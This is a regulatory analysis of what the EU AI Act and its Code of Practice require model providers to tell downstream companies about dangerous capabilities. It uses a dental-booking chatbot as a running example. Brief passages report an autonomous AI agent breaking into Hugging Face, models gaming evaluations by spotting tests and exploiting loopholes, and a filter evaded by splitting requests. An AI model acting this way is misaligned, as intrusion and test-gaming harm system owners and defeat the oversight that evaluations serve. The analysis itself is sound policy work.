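# Disclosing dangerous AI capabilities to downstream providers: what model documentation must cover and what it can leave out

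## What is model documentation, and who is it written for?

Model documentation is the written information that an artificial intelligence model's developer gives other people about how the model was trained and tested, what it can and cannot do, how to connect it to other software, and which uses are forbidden. Companies that build products on someone else's model depend on this information because they usually cannot look inside the model and can seldom afford to test it thoroughly. In the European Union, the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, made part of this documentation mandatory. But a model can do many things its developer never set out to offer, some of them dangerous, and no article of the Act explicitly settles whether the developer must tell these companies about them.

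### The supply chain

Suppose a dental practice has a chat assistant on its website that patients use to book appointments. The practice rents the assistant from a small software company, which pays a large AI developer for access to the language model that produces the replies. In this report, the AI developer is the model provider, the software company is the downstream provider, and the dental practice is the deployer. The Act treats the model separately from the finished product, which it calls an "AI system". The company that puts the system on the market has duties of its own.

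The model in this chain is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Nobody can list every task that qualifies, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative. A model trained with ten times as much computation still falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

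A downstream company can sometimes become the model provider. A developer outside Europe is normally still the provider if it offers its model on the EU market, whether by download, through a cloud service or through an application programming interface (which lets other software send requests to the model). But if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and a software company builds the model into a European product anyway, the European Commission treats the software company as the model provider, with the documentation duties that follow. A company can also become the provider by retraining a model heavily enough. The indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original, and the company's documentation then needs to cover only the modification. Few companies come near that threshold at present. A firm that adjusts a model on a few thousand appointment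 conversations remains a downstream provider and still needs documentation from the original developer.

### Dangerous, unintended, or merely possible

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a weapon. An unintended capability is anything a model can do that its provider did not set out to offer. Many unintended capabilities are harmless. For example, a model sold for English customer service may turn out to write decent Welsh. A dangerous capability can also be intended, as when a developer offers a model to security firms that attack their clients' networks with permission. Documentation gets difficult when a capability is both dangerous and unintended. Such capabilities arise because a language model's skills overlap. Even if nobody planned it, a model that has learned to find and repair bugs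 has also learned much of what it takes to exploit them.

Propensity means how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users, while capability means what it is able to do. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The break-in reflected both the models' capability to do it and their propensity to do it when nobody expected it. A company could know about the capability without suspecting the propensity.

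Developers look for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks from the activity they fear, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer or solving the problems a novice would meet in a laboratory, and scoring the results. In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, testers try to get the model to behave harmfully or to do things it would normally refuse. To measure propensities, they put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and record how often it does.

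Tests for dangerous capabilities often give unclear results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a finding is awkward to document for a customer because it doesn't establish whether the model has the capability. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and they more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed before release. Even a candid provider can disclose only what it has found or has reason to suspect.

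### Three audiences

Model providers write documentation for authorities, downstream providers and the public. Article 53 of the Act requires them to give each audience different information. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the wording as amended to 27 July 2026.

Article 53(1)(a) requires a provider to keep an up-to-date technical file on the model for authorities, recording how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found. Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents. The provider has to hand over the file only when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, asks for it. National authorities that need the file for their own work can have the AI Office request it on their behalf, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

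Under Article 53(1)(b), the European Commission expects model providers to give downstream providers documentation without waiting for a request. The documents must contain at least the elements in Annex XII, including the tasks the provider intends the model to perform. They must also let downstream providers "have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and comply with their own obligations under the Act. Neither requirement removes protection for the model provider's intellectual property, confidential business information or trade secrets.

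Point (a), for authorities, expressly covers evaluation results, which point (b) does not mention. Only point (b) has the broad phrase about capabilities, and neither point uses the word "dangerous". The European Commission's *Recital 101* page reproduces the relevant recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles. It says downstream providers need to understand models and their capabilities so that they can integrate the models into products and fulfil obligations "under this or other regulations". It also calls for "proportionate" transparency, which a provider reluctant to disclose could cite in its favour.

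Article 53 gives the public the least information. Point (d) requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, following an AI Office template, but such a summary reveals little about what a model can do. Outsiders learn about a model's abilities mainly from system cards, in which developers describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Downstream providers can read system cards too, which complicates any complaint that a developer failed to inform them.

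Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from points (a) and (b), unless the model falls into the systemic-risk class described below. The European Commission interprets the exemption as excluding providers that limit the licence to research, charge for use, or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. An exempt provider must still publish information about the model's usage that covers at least its input and output types, capabilities and limitations, and it is again unclear which capabilities the provider has to describe.

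### Systemic-risk models

The Act places heavier duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for counting as general-purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

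Providers cannot gain an exemption from the classification by pointing to safeguards they have added or plan to add. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risk, and the safeguards are only the provider's way of managing it. Classification therefore depends on what the model could do without its refusals and filters.

Providers in this class must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks that concern the Commission include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These are largely the dangerous capabilities and propensities that a downstream provider might want to know about.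 But Article 55 sets the duties to look for them, separately from the duty in Article 53(1)(b) to inform downstream providers.

The class can miss capable models. The European Commission itself calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, it need not count the computation used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore inherit considerable ability and stay under the threshold. The Commission could still designate it as part of the class, but until then the provider would have no Article 55 duty to test for dangerous capabilities, and a downstream provider might be relying on documentation from a company that had never tested for them.

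### The standing of the Code of Practice

Most large providers show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to those with systemic-risk models. The Transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a template for the information that Article 53 requires.

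The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency rules. Soares reports that Meta had not signed any chapter by late July 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either. A software company that builds on a model from one of these last four developers is entitled to the same information under Article 53, unless the open-source exemption applies, but it cannot assume that the information will arrive on the Code's form.

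Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission will focus on whether signatories follow it, and may count that in their favour when setting fines. Providers that don't sign should expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

Following the Code does not by itself establish compliance with the Act. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One of its recitals says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, do carry that presumption for the obligations they cover. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union. If an item on the Model Documentation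 Form requires less than Article 53(1)(b) does, the article prevails.

### Which duties apply when

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers begin to apply, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, with fines if necessary |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment |
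| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce model providers' duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). The staff exercising these powers is small. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 people, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team.

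Article 111(3), in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission treats the provider's further development of a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and it applies the extension to that whole life. An updated version of an older model may therefore still fall under the 2027 deadline, so a downstream provider should consider asking when the underlying model first reached the European market.

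The Omnibus also postponed the dates for high-risk systems, which affects documentation indirectly. Article 53(1)(b) requires that downstream providers get enough information to meet their own obligations, and the heaviest obligations for makers of high-risk systems have not yet begun. The dental booking assistant is probably not high-risk anyway. Its maker must ensure that patients know they are dealing with a machine, which hardly requires knowing about the model's hacking skills. Any claim the maker has to that information rests mostly on the provision's other requirement, a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations.

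Suppose the developer of the model behind the dentist's chat window finds in testing that the model can write working attack code. The developer describes the model to the software company as suited to conversation, drafting and summarising, and its acceptable use policy forbids hacking. Every statement in the documentation is true. May a provider describe only what its model is for, or must it also say what else the model can do?

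## Must a description of intended tasks mention what else a model can do?

Annex XII, read on its own, does not require a description of intended tasks to mention what else a model can do. The annex is the Act's minimum list of what a model provider must tell downstream providers, and a provider can complete every item without mentioning that its model writes working attack code. Article 53(1)(b) may require more, because it refers more broadly to a "good understanding" of capabilities. But a provider preparing its documentation will naturally start from the list.

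### Annex XII, item by item

The official text is on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. The July 2026 amendments to the Act left it unchanged.

| Item | What the provider must describe |
|---|---|
| 1(a) | The tasks it intends the model to perform, and the types of AI system that can incorporate the model |
| 1(b) | Acceptable use policies |
| 1(c) | Release date and methods of distribution |
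| 1(d) | How the model interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware or software |
| 1(e) | Versions of relevant software |
| 1(f) | Architecture and number of parameters |
| 1(g) | Type and format of inputs and outputs |
| 1(h) | Licence |
| 2(a) | Technical means of integration, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools |
| 2(b) | Inputs and outputs again, with their maximum size |
| 2(c) | Data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin and curation |

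No item in the annex covers evaluation results, dangerous capabilities, known failures or misuse. A provider could argue that the omission is deliberate, since Article 53 expressly includes evaluation results in the file for authorities. But the annex begins with "at least", so the list is a minimum.

Item 2(c) requires the provider to describe the data it used for testing, but not to report how the model performed. A developer that tested its model on hacking exercises might mention them here, and a careful reader would then know that the developer had considered whether the model could hack. But much of the answer on the Code of Practice's template consists of tick-boxes for the type of data (text, images, audio, video) and its source, such as web crawling or user data.

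Item 1(a) covers the tasks a model "is intended to perform", which depend on the provider's plans, and the types of system into which it "can be integrated", which sound like a matter of fact. A model that writes working attack code can go into a tool for testing a company's network defences, so on a literal reading a provider that knows this should list such tools even if it never planned for them. The list would not show how good the model is, though. And "can" may mean only that the connection is technically possible or that the licence allows it.

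Item 1(d) also contains the word "can". A provider might explain there that the model can operate a browser or run commands on a computer, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about attacks. But the item concerns connections to software outside the model, whether that software is a dentist's booking calendar or a stranger's server.

EU legislators can require providers to disclose failures when they want to. The regulation that left Annex XII unchanged also rewrote Article 25(2), which applies, for example, when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the text on EUR-Lex. This duty covers AI systems rather than models, and it takes effect with the high-risk rules, the first of which apply from December 2027.

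### The Form's entries on use

The Code's template, the Model Documentation Form, has three entries about use. Providers must give all three to downstream providers, and to authorities that request them. For the acceptable use policy, the provider links to it, attaches a copy or states that it has none.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lets the provider describe, under "Intended uses", either the uses it intends, such as translation, customer support or programming assistance, or the uses it restricts or prohibits. The recommended length is 200 words. In the entry on the type and nature of AI systems, which can be up to 300 words, the provider likewise lists either systems that can incorporate the model or systems that should not.

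The second option under "Intended uses" is for the provider to list prohibited uses "beyond those prohibited by EU or international law". EU law already requires member states to make hacking a crime, and international law bans biological weapons, so a provider that chooses this option can apparently leave the most dangerous uses off its list.

The provider may also enter "N/A" if neither kind of list is compatible with its licence, for example because the licence allows any use of the model. Most providers with such permissive licences don't need the Form at all, because of the open-source exemption. That exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so "N/A" is likely to be most useful to providers of very capable open models, whose customers have the most reason to ask about dangerous capabilities. The entry on system types has no "N/A" option, so even these providers must fill it in.

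It is doubtful that a list of prohibited uses satisfies Annex XII, because item 1(a) requires the tasks the provider intends, and such a list does not state them. If the provider were taken to intend everything it hasn't forbidden, the intended tasks of a capable model would include writing attack code for a client who had agreed to it. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the Act, finds "significant omissions and misstatements" in the Code, some of which may create a compliance risk for companies that rely on it. The choice the Code offers under "Intended uses" may be one of these.

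### One model, two honest descriptions

The developer of the model behind the dentist's chat window, here called Sorrel, knows from testing that it can write working attack code. The Form permits the developer to complete the entries in either of the following two ways.

| Entry | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | We intend Sorrel for drafting and summarising text, translation, customer support, scheduling and programming assistance. | Customers may not use Sorrel for political campaigning or to develop competing models. |
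| Type and nature of AI systems | Conversational assistants and decision support systems. | Customers should not integrate Sorrel into surveillance systems or cybersecurity products. |

The software company learns from the first version that its booking assistant is the kind of product the developer had in mind. The closest thing to a warning is "programming assistance", which nearly every modern language model offers. An engineer might well guess from this that the model can also help with attacks, but the developer's tests established more specifically that the attack code works.

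The second version is less helpful about what Sorrel is for. The company has to infer that a booking assistant is acceptable because it isn't forbidden. The word "cybersecurity" might make the company curious, but it can't tell from the Form why that use is excluded. Sorrel may be alarmingly good at attacking networks or too unreliable to defend them, or the developer may sell its own security product and not want competition.

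If the developer replaced Sorrel with a weaker model that could not write attack code at all, it could reuse either version of the entry and change only the name. The entries are therefore no evidence of whether the model can write attack code.

A later discovery would not necessarily change the intended uses either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to updating the documentation when the information in it changes, but Sorrel's intended uses would stay the same if the developer learned about the attack code a year after release. Late discoveries are quite likely. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

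The model template in *TechOps* (2025), a set of open documentation templates for the AI Act, goes further than this. It covers intended and unintended uses, evaluation metrics, and applications for which the model is unsuitable. Developers who build on the model can add to a section on its known usages. A company that completed the template would have to think about more than its own plans. But "unsuitable" is ambiguous in the same way as Sorrel's cybersecurity exclusion, because it could just mean that the model is bad at the job.

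### Where "intended purpose" comes from

EU product safety law has long described products by their intended use. Under the medical devices regulation of 2017, a device's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. A company that sells a wristband for counting steps would need clinical evidence to sell the same wristband for detecting an irregular heartbeat, because that use makes it a medical device. Because advertising counts, the company can't avoid this requirement by printing "for leisure use only" on the box while promising a diagnosis on its website.

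EU machinery law also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they design a machine. This is use that goes against the instructions but that people will predictably attempt, such as removing a guard to clear a jam faster.

The AI Act adopts both concepts for AI systems. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 13, for example, uses both concepts when it requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell deployers about known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, both in intended use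 and in foreseeable misuse.

Annex XII's item on intended tasks resembles the concept of intended purpose, and the Form's entry on intended uses repeats the list of sources in Article 3(12) almost word for word. Neither document has an equivalent of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A model provider can therefore describe its intentions as a device manufacturer would, without saying what people will predictably do instead.

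The older approach works because a wristband or a machine does only a few things, whereas a general-purpose model is in its legal category because it does so many. The definition in Article 3(63), which appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* page, applies however the provider brings the model to market. Marketing a model narrowly therefore doesn't make it less general in law, yet item 1(a) lets the provider describe it narrowly to the people who build on it. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, so the item on intended tasks seems to belong with the rules for systems.

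Misuse is also hard to define when a product has almost no specific purpose. The Form gives a "variety of natural language tasks" as one example of an intended use, a description that also covers writing a fraudulent email.

It is unclear who sets the intended purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, holds that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines it, because the user decides what to do with the tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from the provider's materials. If these present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat such uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's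 examples or marketing promote them. DLA Piper cites the draft as clarifying who sets the purpose, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

The draft guidelines are not binding and concern only whether a system is high-risk, which depends on areas such as recruitment, not hacking. They would not require Sorrel's developer to disclose the attack code. Their reasoning is still awkward for a developer that advertises a model as able to do almost anything but lists five modest uses in its documentation.

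*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that model providers should say clearly whether, and under what conditions, their model suits the intended high-risk use. A company making software to screen job applicants would learn more from that than from a list of intended tasks. But a model that suits recruitment may also be able to write attack code, which a statement about its suitability for recruitment need not mention.

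For one type of harm, legislators no longer rely on intended purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A company that builds a photo-editing app on someone else's image model could therefore break the law because of an ability that no list of intended tasks would mention. The Act has no comparable test for attack code.

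### What a ban reveals about ability

The acceptable use policy is probably the only document on the Annex XII list where the software company will see hacking mentioned. If the policy forbids customers to use Sorrel to write malware, can the company infer that Sorrel is able to write it?

A customer can't confidently infer from a ban on a use that a model is capable of it, because developers tend to ban the same things whatever the model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Only nine of the 30 policies were specific to a particular model. If a developer has ten models under one policy that bans writing attack code, and two of them can write code that works, a customer who picks a model at random has a two-in-ten chance of getting one with the skill, whether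 or not they read the policy.

Meta's policies show how little the wording can vary between models. The list of prohibited uses in the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* begins with unlawful activity, naming violence or terrorism first and then the exploitation of children. The lists in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and in the policy for Chameleon begin identically, although Llama 4 is much more capable than Llama 2 and Chameleon handles images as well as text.

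Very small models are documented in the same way. The Llama 3.2 family includes a model with only about a billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, and its licence requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Microsoft's *Llama 3.2 1B* page lists intended uses such as chat, summarisation and mobile writing assistants. For out-of-scope uses, it mostly refers readers to the law, the licence and the acceptable use policy, so a reader looking there for what the model might do wrong would find Meta's rules for customers instead.

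The absence of a ban is no more informative. Klyman found explicit bans on misinformation in 26 of the 30 policies, but on weapons in only seven. This does not show that the other 23 developers' models were useless for making weapons. Klyman counted a restriction only where the policy named it in nearly identical language, so a general ban on illegal activity would not have counted. The number of prohibited uses in a policy also reflects drafting style. Anthropic's policy listed 69, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, listed 14.

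Developers sometimes ban a use that they have also made the model less able to perform. Klyman notes that developers frequently filter their training data to remove material relevant to forbidden requests, and that many train their models to refuse such requests. Filtering may leave a model unable to do what the policy forbids, but refusal training usually leaves the ability in place, and a determined user may be able to access it. The policy's wording is the same in both cases. Developers also use these policies to keep out competitors or particular industries, so some bans have little to do with danger.

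A ban establishes the customer's legal position because the policy is part of a contract, and a developer can limit or close the account of a customer who breaks it. Model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, often list out-of-scope uses too, but Klyman points out that they are not enforceable contracts. Occasionally, a ban may also indicate that a model has a dangerous capability. If a developer added a detailed clause about attacking power stations to the policy for a single new model, its customers would have good reason to ask why.

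One provision of the Act, the new Article 25(2), does remove a duty to disclose when a provider forbids a use. A provider that has clearly specified that its AI system is not to become a high-risk one does not have to hand over documentation or explain known failures to a company that makes it high-risk anyway. Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII contain no such exception. If the "good understanding" that Article 53 requires extends to Sorrel's attack code, the developer's ban on hacking does not justify leaving it out.

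## What do regulators receive that downstream providers do not?

Regulators can obtain an account of how and why the developer trained a model as it did, the model's test results and, for the most capable models, a long report on dangerous capabilities. Downstream providers receive none of this automatically. Two annexes to the AI Act set out what each group receives. The Code of Practice largely follows them, but its template has no line for test results, even in the parts for regulators.

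### Annex XI against Annex XII

Annex XI lists the minimum information that the documentation for authorities must contain. Section 1 applies to every general-purpose model outside the open-source exemption, and Section 2 adds items for systemic-risk models. The table compares both sections with Annex XII, the list for downstream providers.

| Information | Annex XI, Section 1 (all models) | Annex XI, Section 2 (systemic-risk models) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
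|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release, licence, architecture, size, inputs and outputs | Yes | – | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | Yes | – | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software, and software versions | No | – | Yes |
| Type, origin and curation of data | Yes | – | Yes |
| Amount and scope of data, how the provider obtained it, and measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | – | No |
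| Design of the model and its training, with reasons | Yes | – | No |
| Computation, training time and energy | Yes | – | No |
| Evaluation strategies and results | No, but Article 53(1)(a) requires results | Yes | No |
| Adversarial testing | No | Yes | No |
| Alignment and fine-tuning | Not by name | Yes | No |
| Architecture of the surrounding system | No | Yes | No |

Annex XII does not require developers to tell downstream providers how they shaped the model's behaviour or how it performed in tests, although a dangerous capability would be most likely to show up in that information. Downstream providers do get the information that helps them connect the model to a product, including more about outside hardware and software than the authorities get.

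Section 2 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to record its evaluation methods and results for authorities, including how it identified the model's limitations. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". Both provisions refer to limitations, but the Act does not connect the two duties.

The item on adversarial testing covers only the measures the provider put in place to conduct it. A provider that read this literally could describe just who attacked the model and by what methods. The findings would belong under evaluation results.

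For other models, only Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to document evaluation results. Section 1 of the annex omits this requirement, so a provider that followed only that section would miss it. The article also does not specify what the provider must test for. A developer that had only measured how well its model translates could file those scores and have nothing to report about attack code.

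### The Form's three columns

The Model Documentation Form combines the lists in one document. Three boxes beside each entry show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. A signatory must have all the information ready when it places the model on the market. It then keeps the authorities' part until the AI Office requests it.

The Code restricts those requests. Oliver and Bommasani (2025) explain in the introduction to the final Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that a request will state its legal basis and purpose, and will cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's task at the time. Their main example of a national authority's task is checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. The dental booking assistant is probably not high-risk, so the authority in the dentist's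 country might never have grounds to see the file. Many models may have a file that nobody outside the company has read.

Some entries also come in different degrees of precision, as the European Commission's version of the Form shows.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 15–50 billion | The same range |
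| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Subject areas, regions and languages of the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Data curation | Description | Description | Description |
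| Measures to detect unsuitable or biased data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Required hardware and software | Nothing | Nothing | Description |
| Evaluation results | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The Form's row on parameters falls slightly short of the Act. Annex XII requires the provider to tell downstream providers the "number of parameters", while the Form requires only a range. The difference matters little for a booking assistant, but it is another sign that completing the Form may not satisfy the annex.

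The missing computation figure matters more, because without it a downstream provider can't tell from its part of the Form whether the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The provider therefore may not know whether the developer was legally required to test for dangerous capabilities.

In the entry on the training process, the provider of an ordinary model would describe its alignment work, meaning the training that makes a model behave as its developer wants. The Form's example mentions training on human preferences "to align the model with human values". If the developer of Sorrel, the model behind the dentist's chat window, had trained it to refuse requests for attack code, it could say so here. The authorities could then learn that Sorrel's refusals come from training, which usually leaves the underlying ability in place, while the software company would see only that the model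 refuses.

A developer that removes dangerous material from its training data has some choice about who finds out. Downstream providers and authorities can both see filtering recorded under data curation, but only authorities can see the entry on unsuitable sources. The Form's example of curation is removing advertisements, while its examples of unsuitable sources include illegal content and images of child abuse. Instructions for exploiting software flaws, which are often legal to publish and useful to defenders, do not clearly fit either entry.

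The Form's closest entry to test results covers additional assets the provider makes available, such as "model evaluation code". A downstream provider could learn from it where to get the developer's tests without learning how the model scored.

### How the line for test results disappeared

Early drafts of the Code did include an entry for test results. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. In the November draft, the entry was for authorities only, and signatories would use it to describe their tests and the results or to disclose that they had done no testing.

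*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, December 2024) shortened the entry to "a description of all tests and test results", again for authorities only. It is the only entry in the table that cites Article 53(1)(a) as its legal basis rather than Annex XI or Annex XII.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani), published in March, dropped the entry. It replaced the table with the Form, which had a separate part where providers of systemic-risk models would describe their evaluations and results, adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning, unless they had already done so in a separate safety report. The Form had no equivalent part for other models. The introductory note presents the Form as a way to streamline compliance and does not mention the deletion.

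The final Form dropped the systemic-risk part too. The Transparency chapter now covers only Annex XII and Section 1 of Annex XI, and leaves Section 2 to the Safety and Security chapter. The gap probably arose because the drafters treated the duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) as equivalent to the annexes, and so left out a requirement that, for ordinary models, appears only in the article.

Despite the omission, the article still requires providers to document their results. The omission probably does little harm to the AI Office, because signatories also commit to giving the Office any additional information it needs for its tasks. According to Mondaq, one set of the Office's first formal requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates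 these first requests to 24 August 2026, five days earlier than Mondaq does.

Downstream providers would not have received test results under either of the drafts that contained the entry. The drafts give no reason for this choice, and the Code cannot narrow the Act, which weakens any argument by a developer that the drafters saw no need for downstream providers to have the results. The drafters did expect these providers to need more than the standard entries. The March draft committed signatories to giving them any additional information necessary for a good understanding of the model. Under the final text, downstream providers must request additional information, and they can get only what is relevant for integrating the model into their own system, but signatories must normally provide it within 14 days.

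### The Safety and Security Model Report

The Code's third chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for a systemic-risk model by the time they place the model on the market, without waiting for a request. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

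Suppose Sorrel is below the systemic-risk threshold, and its developer also sells a larger model, Bracken, which is above it. The developer has signed the Code. Bracken can also write working attack code, and the software company could use either model for its booking assistant.

The report on Bracken must describe the model's capabilities and propensities, and how it differs from the developer's other models. It must also include the principles the developer wants Bracken to follow, the topics on which Bracken should refuse instructions, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins).

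The developer must include all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, and say how it ran and scored the tests. It compares Bracken's scores with human scores where possible. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the quality of the attack code themselves.

A poor score can mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, so the report must explain how they drew out the model's abilities. The testers must be at least as skilled at this as the people likely to misuse the model. They must also test it with tools and software that match what it will have in expected products, as far as the developer knows. The developer might therefore have tested Bracken in a set-up much like the booking assistant, but the company that makes the assistant would have no automatic right to the results.

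The report compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It must describe each safety measure and its limitations. For example, if a filter stops most requests for attack code but fails when someone splits the request into harmless-looking pieces, the report should disclose this to the AI Office.

Signatories must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model and attach any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality. They can do without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. In either case, the signatory's own report must justify the lack of outside evaluators.

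Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where the model makes weapons much easier to develop or acquire
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which a model might enable by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them
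- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. An assistant that could talk a few dental patients into revealing their card numbers would seriously worry its maker, but this alone might not count as a systemic risk, so even the full Model Report could leave out something a downstream provider needs to know.

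The developer has to update the report if, for example, Bracken's capabilities change materially or a serious incident undermines the case for its safety. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months. If new tests showed that Bracken was twice as good at attacking networks, the developer would probably have to revise the report, but the part of the Form that the software company receives could stay the same.

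Few developers write Model Reports. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the computation threshold within a few years. A provider that has not signed the Code doesn't have to produce a Model Report in the Code's format, but must still document what Section 2 of Annex XI requires. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has committed to reporting to the AI Office but not to using the Form that informs downstream providers.

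### When a summary becomes public

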